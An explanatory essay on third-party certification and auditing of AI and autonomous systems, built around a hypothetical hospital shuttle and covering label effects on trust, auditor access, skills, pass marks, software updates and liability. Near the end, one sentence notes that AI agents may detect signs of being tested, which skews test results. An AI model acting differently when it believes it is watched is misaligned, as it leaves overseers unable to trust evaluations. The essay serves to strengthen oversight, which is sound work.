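People soon see for themselves how a system performs, and this seems to affect their trust more than the label does. Tausch and colleagues told half of their participants that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a much larger difference than any certificate produced in the same study, even though the researchers had named market conditions as part of the reason for the adviser's results.

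*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, covers a study in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, participants with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. A certified system that performed badly violated people's expectations more than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust. The certificate's one useful effect was that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often.

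Judging a shuttle's safety from one's own rides is reasonable when failures are common enough to notice, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a passenger has taken 1,000 five-mile rides without harm, the same standard that required 300 million miles from a test fleet would rule out only a death rate above about one per 1,700 miles, which is roughly 60,000 times the American average. Yet the passenger will probably feel sure of the shuttle by then. An outside check is most useful for dangers that passengers cannot learn about from riding, but they may have stopped thinking about the certificate long before their thousandth ride.

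### The developer's label and the outsider's

When researchers ask who should certify AI, people mostly prefer outsiders. In the Swiss survey, 49 per cent of answers to an open question named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people separately and heard that auditors should have no financial ties to the organisations they audit. Participants in another study, summarised by OwnYourAI, agreed that high-risk AI needs mandatory certification and stronger government oversight. The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* were more divided between self-certification and third-party certification.

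Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), tested approval of different certifiers in an online experiment covering four areas in which AI makes decisions. People approved most of government certifiers, then non-profits, then for-profit companies. This suggests that a private assessor paid by the developer might reassure people less than a public authority would. It does not directly show that people prefer outside certifiers to developers, since commercial testing companies are outsiders too.

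People may also say they prefer outside certifiers yet not notice who awarded the label on a particular product. Few studies directly test whether they notice. The British and Swiss experiments compared an outsider's label with no label, but not with a label the developer awarded itself. The closest comparison is in the German study, which described one adviser as mathematically proven without naming an outside body that had carried out the proof. People trusted this adviser and the TÜV-certified one almost equally, but trusted neither more than an adviser presented without a proof or certificate.

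A car maker can call its AI "trustworthy" without any certificate, and the word alone may have some effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

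Researchers could directly test whether outside assurance raises trust by showing two groups the same shuttle with the same sticker, telling one group that the maker awarded it and the other that an independent body did. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, they would need about 800 people, fewer than de Almeida and colleagues recruited for their third experiment.

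### Labels without a check behind them

A label can raise trust even when nobody has checked the product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people smart fridges and voice assistants with a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness. The products were invented, so nobody had assessed them, but a higher level on the label still raised trust, the intention to use the product and the price people thought it was worth. De Almeida and colleagues also used fictional systems. In their second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised belief in the system's competence by about half a point more than a plain label did, though the longer label involved no extra checking.

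Participants reasonably believed what the researchers told them, so the experiments show that people respond to labels but not whether they can tell a deserved label from an undeserved one. *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey by Amtivo, gives reason to doubt that they can. The company mixed three invented trust marks, including one for a fictitious electrical safety authority, with ten real ones, and reports that one person in three fell for the fakes. However, Amtivo sells certification and benefits from concern about fakes, and the marks were for ordinary trades and reviews rather than AI.

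Even an honest label can mislead people about its scope. Tausch and colleagues describe research from 1999 in which consumers took a seal covering online shops' business and security practices as a sign that the products were good. UL 4600's independent assessor mainly audits whether a safety case is complete and traceable, but a passenger who saw a sticker mentioning the standard could easily think that somebody outside the company had tested the shuttle's driving. Some of the Swiss interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

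A missing label is just as easy to misread, because under a voluntary scheme an unlabelled shuttle may have failed its assessment or never had one. Suppose half of the 100 makers apply to the careful assessor, and safe and unsafe designs are equally likely to be submitted. The assessor labels 40 designs, and 42 of the other 60 are safe. A passenger's confidence that an unlabelled shuttle is safe should therefore fall only from 80 to 70 per cent.

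People may react too little or too much to a missing label. Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium label, as if they could infer nothing from the label's absence. The British participants, who were told that a system had no certificate, rated it lower if they had also seen a labelled rival. If a hospital ran a labelled shuttle alongside an equally safe unlabelled one, patients might wait for the labelled one.

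## What hinders outside assessors in practice

Many autonomous systems never reach an assessor. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 per cent of the 41 developers who answered a question about certification said their system had gone through a certification process.

That figure is a rough guide at best. The developers answered in spring 2019, before UL 4600 existed, and the researchers recruited them through contacts, mailing lists and conferences. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13 to 40 per cent. Some of those who said yes named an internal standard, so they may have certified their own systems. Many respondents were researchers, whose prototypes may not have needed a certificate,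 yet 45 per cent of those who rated their application said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The survey had no question about why the other systems were uncertified.

### Access to the system and its records

Assurance firms told the UK government that clients often withhold information the firms need. According to the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), clients do this because they want to protect commercial secrets, put delivery first, or don't realise how risky their system is. Some also fear handing over more than the assessor needs and weakening their own security.

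Limited access restricts what an assessor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of tests from outside the model, some internal papers, the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment |
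| 2 | Months of work, a partial view inside the system, staff interviews, samples of logs | Careless safety work, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, a long-running cover-up |
| 3 | Years of work, full access to every model and decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous checks, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

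At the first level, the assessor would ride in the shuttle, test it and read the maker's hazard list. At the second, the assessor would repeat some of the maker's brake tests and confirm that the shuttles in service run the software the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that auditors had already piloted the first level and could reach the second within months if companies invested in it. They considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

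Documents alone can mislead even an expert reader. Engineers often record hazards in a table that lists each way a part can fail and what would follow. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) describes two such tables that look identical, although engineers worked through the hazards for one and accepted the other from an AI system without doing so. If the AI left out a coat caught in the shuttle's door, and the engineers checked only the rows it had written, nothing in the table would show the omission. The paper's remedy is to ask how people and AI divided the work, whether the AI performs well enough on comparable tasks, and where each safety claim came from. The maker also supplies those answers, so the assessor would do well to ask for dated drafts and interview the engineers separately.

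An assessor can also judge one system correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI company runs many models at once, and that an internal one may have wider permissions than the public product. Similarly, an assessor might approve a daytime hospital shuttle while its maker tests experimental planning software on a night route between depots.

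Companies considering a merger share secrets safely by letting a small, separate team read confidential files in a controlled room. In a similar way, testers of AI models can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where they can run a model but not copy it, and where the developer cannot watch the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

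Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, consider letting a supplier disclose only what its component guarantees and under which assumptions, and keep the rest of its assurance case private. (An assurance case is a safety case that may also cover other properties, such as security.) For example, a supplier might guarantee that its infrared camera detects every person, assuming their body heat shows through their clothes. A shuttle maker could then check that assumption against thick winter coats without learning how the camera works. But the hidden part might have a flaw that the maker knows about and the supplier never considered. Adler and Klaes call the conflict between secrecy and safety fundamental.

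Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the shuttle's maker withheld its record of emergency stops, the assessor would report the claims that depend on it as unsupported. This works only if the maker cannot cancel the assessment or keep the report to itself.

### People who know enough

Adler and Klaes discussed assurance cases with German manufacturers, accident insurers and standards bodies. They found that auditing the case for an AI safety function takes deep knowledge of both safety engineering and data science. Experts in each field are scarce, and people with a rich background in both are "extremely rare". The shuttle's assessor also needs to understand road traffic.

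The British roadmap estimates that 12,500 people work in AI assurance in the UK, but that figure covers everything from bias audits to governance advice. Firms there report difficulty hiring people with the full range of skills, and mostly train auditors themselves. Certificates for individual assessors exist, but none come from a body approved by the national accreditation service. A hospital hiring an assessor therefore has no easy way to tell a good one from a bad one.

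Rules that protect independence further reduce the number of available assessors. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. Suppose 60 people in a country could competently judge the shuttle's planner, and 40 of them work for vehicle makers. If 10 of the other 20 left a maker too recently and 4 others have advised the shuttle's maker, only 6 remain. These figures are invented, but any small profession will have the same difficulty if its main employers are the companies it assesses.

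A lead auditor can assemble a team of specialists instead of looking for one person who knows everything, but the team may miss a fault that involves more than one specialty, such as the shuttle's failure to detect a pedestrian in a pale coat. The machine-learning specialist might tolerate this failure because a monitor exists, and the safety engineer might verify the monitor without asking where its list of obstacles comes from. At least one team member has to understand both specialists' work well enough to connect the two.

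The British government decided to build an assurance profession first because it judged the market too young for accrediting firms or certifying their methods. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), an AI Assurance Consortium launched in June, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information assessors need. Professional certification would come later. This order is sensible, since nobody can examine candidates before agreeing what they should know, but it will not produce an assessor for the shuttle soon.

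### Standards without a pass mark

A skilled assessor with full access still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under UL 4600, the developer's own safety case defines the acceptable risk. *The Safety of Autonomy* criticizes standards and guidelines for autonomous systems for generally setting goals without objective criteria for compliance.

Honest assessors can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they compare a system with different drivers. Suppose the evidence suggests that an autonomous shuttle would kill one person per 120 million miles. An assessor who compares it with the average American driver, at a little over one death per 100 million miles, would pass it. Another might use the "careful and competent" driver in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, estimate that driver's rate at one death per 200 million miles, and fail the shuttle.

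Adler and Klaes want different auditors to reach the same verdict on the same safety case. They found that an existing framework for reviewing safety cases explains how to assess a case but not when to accept it. They also cite a review of methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, which found no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy.

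Older safety standards set numerical failure limits that machine learning can hardly meet. At the strictest level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained classifiers on common tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even with many of the usual precautions. They warned in 2022 that some machines might stay off the European market even though they would make work safer. Their alternative is to use a trained model only where conventional software cannot do the job, and to limit the damage from its errors. The maker would then argue that errors are as rare as reasonably practicable and below a target rate. Someone would still have to set that target and judge what is reasonably practicable.

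*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a scheme by Myers and Saigol that separates driving rules a vehicle must always obey from rules that limit how often bad outcomes may happen. The shuttle's assessor could check a rule of the first kind, such as stopping at red lights, case by case, and one violation would be enough to fail the shuttle. To check a rule of the second kind, the assessor would need an agreed limit and enough driving to estimate how often the outcome happens.

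The lack of benchmarks also affects regulators. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulators and assurance bodies, in fields including nuclear power, railways, shipping and aviation. A group that discussed railway inspection robots concluded that missing standards complicate approval. The organisers propose reference assurance cases that developers could adapt for their own robots. These would show assessors what a good case looks like, but a developer might copy the argument and overlook its assumptions. Participants raised a similar problem with robots that owners use for tasks beyond their original safety limits.

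Some requirements are hard to write down at all. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a consensus view from an IEEE working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) observe that we expect people to act reasonably but struggle to turn "reasonable" into a specification. For example, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it cannot decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. The vehicle's maker has to choose one of these in advance, and the assessor needs some basis for judging whether that choice was right.

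### Software that changes after approval

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee that over-the-air updates would completely overwhelm American regulators, who had already struggled for years with software recalls. Reassessing the whole shuttle after every update would take too long, but ignoring updates would leave the certificate attached to software the shuttle no longer runs. Assessors therefore need to work out which claims each update affects.

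| Change to the shuttle | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the planner | Road and simulator tests of the planner | Proofs and separate tests of the monitor |
| Different brake pads | Stopping distances and the monitor's switching distance | Tests of obstacle detection |
| Different radar | Tests of obstacle detection and the allowance for sensor error | Brake tests |
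| Extension of the route past a school | The hazard list and estimates of how often each situation arises | Brake tests on the same road surface |

Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks to match the speed of change. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and look at new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor settings for changes. Each finding would include its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stopped being true.

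A continuous assurance case would apply the same idea to the safety argument itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A separate safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it at a higher one. Its safety argument is a tree of claims, each with a link to its evidence and an estimate of the cost of producing that evidence again.

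While the robot works, monitors would check the assumptions behind the claims. The system would reopen a claim if a sensor it depended on did not behave as the designers had assumed, or if confidence in the claim fell below a set level, such as 95 per cent. After an update, a tool would sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers would then decide whether each doubtful claim needed a new proof, a simulation or a review by a person, starting with those that mattered most for safety and cost least to repair.

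The team has built only the part that works before deployment. When an engineer saves a change to a list of required properties, the software rechecks the robot's mathematical model and rewrites the corresponding section of the argument. Engineers still manually insert the links for later monitoring. The team has not yet built the monitors or the handling of updates, and it tested the method on models instead of a working robot.

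The published example also shows why a person still needs to read the argument. One claim is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower mode. The corresponding formula requires only that, at some point, the robot is in that mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that met such radiation twice and slowed down once would satisfy the formula but violate the claim. Using software to rerun the check after every update would not reveal this mismatch.

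The model may also stop matching the real robot or its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues list detecting such mismatches as an open research problem. They suggest that an autonomous system might eventually repeat its own verification after a change, but note that somebody would then have to verify the part that does this.

### Whether a negative opinion stops a release

Many assessors can only advise. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies give evaluators confidential access under private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

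The shuttle's assessor might find, two weeks before launch, that the monitor misses people lying in the road. If the assessor's contract were advisory and gave it no right to publish, the maker could still start the service on time and keep the finding private.

A buyer can impose Koopman's condition, a positive assessment before any release, without waiting for a law. The hospital could also insist on seeing the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their own purchasing, with stricter ones for health and defence. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, suggest that insurers could refuse to insure companies that have not been audited. An insurer's refusal would stop most launches, but a company rich enough to cover its own losses could launch anyway.

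A veto also makes the assessor's mistakes more harmful. Without an agreed pass mark, one unusually strict assessor could keep a good shuttle off the road, and the maker would have no clear ground for appeal. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. A veto would also need a way to settle disagreements over judgement, such as letting either side request a second assessor whom the maker does not choose.

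### Who pays and who answers for a wrong approval

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. Those figures are for leading AI companies, which can easily afford them. A $1 million shuttle assessment would add $100,000 to the cost of each vehicle in a fleet of 10, but $500 in a fleet of 2,000. A start-up that paid $300,000 to have each monthly update assessed would spend $3.6 million a year. Limiting reassessment to the claims an update affects would therefore help small makers most, as would a shared fund like the one that paid the auditors in Gujarat.

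A crash also raises the question of who was responsible. Falco and colleagues describe a self-driving car that crashes because a local garage's flat-tyre repair threw off its sensors. The maker, the garage and the owner could all blame one another, so Falco and colleagues want a record of everyone who has worked on the car, each with their own insurance and accreditation. Koopman wants a simpler rule for victims, under which a computer driver would owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible for any breach. Someone hit by a shuttle that ran a red light could then base a claim on that violation, without having to prove a defect in the software.

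Neither proposal settles the assessor's legal liability. Falco and colleagues wrote that auditors of AI systems were not legally liable for misrepresenting a system's safety, although their reputations would suffer. The researchers also suggested revocable licences for auditors. Courts have disagreed about certifiers' liability in other fields, as in the German and French rulings on TÜV Rheinland.

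Making assessors liable for all the harm could drive them out of the market. Suppose an assessor earns $400,000 for approving the shuttle, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the approval is wrong and leads to a crash that does $60 million of harm. With full liability, the expected cost is $600,000, so a sensible firm would decline the work or fail every system. If the assessor were liable for a tenth of the harm, the expected cost would be $60,000, still enough to give it a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that victims can still recover their losses from someone.

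### What money and law can remove

Falco and colleagues hope to overcome most of these obstacles by copying financial auditing. Independent auditors would judge AI systems either compliant or non-compliant with set rules, while keeping the company's secrets. Insurers, courts and government agencies would enforce the audits. The model has a precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which made listed companies adopt common accounting principles within 18 months of their introduction in 1973.

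Yes-or-no rules work well for questions such as whether the shuttle records its sensor data for crash investigators, but much less well for judging whether a hazard list is complete. Falco and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet written the minimum specifications that highly automated systems would need. Financial auditing has its own weaknesses, which Brundage and colleagues illustrate with the collapses of Enron and Wirecard. Many people believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less.

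Koopman, an advocate of independent assessment, proposes a more modest start for American vehicles. Makers would have to follow their industry's own safety standards, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, and certify their own compliance. Because UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, a maker that skipped one would be making a false declaration. The government could enforce the rule without first hiring hundreds of assessors.

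Legislators could remove several obstacles. They could give assessors a right to see records, require a positive opinion before a system is sold, create a fund to pay for the work, divide liability for mistakes and set a maximum death rate. More money could help train more assessors, though people need years to become expert in several fields.

Nobody yet knows how to prove that a learned perception system fails as rarely as the strictest standards require, how to specify reasonable behaviour in unforeseen situations, or how to detect reliably that a model no longer matches the world. For AI agents, researchers also lack a way to correct test results for the effect of a model detecting signs that it is being tested. A law that required proof of these things today would either keep the systems out of use or produce paperwork that appeared to prove them but didn't.

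Makers can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the machine does. Adler and Klaes describe the first step in European machine safety as inherently safe design, which removes or limits a hazard before anyone adds protective devices. They note that a slower or weaker robot does less work. The hospital shuttle, at 25 kilometres an hour, can stop within a few metres using a radar rule that an assessor can verify now. The faster main-road service would meet more situations that no simple rule covers, and its assessor would depend much more on methods that researchers have yet to develop.
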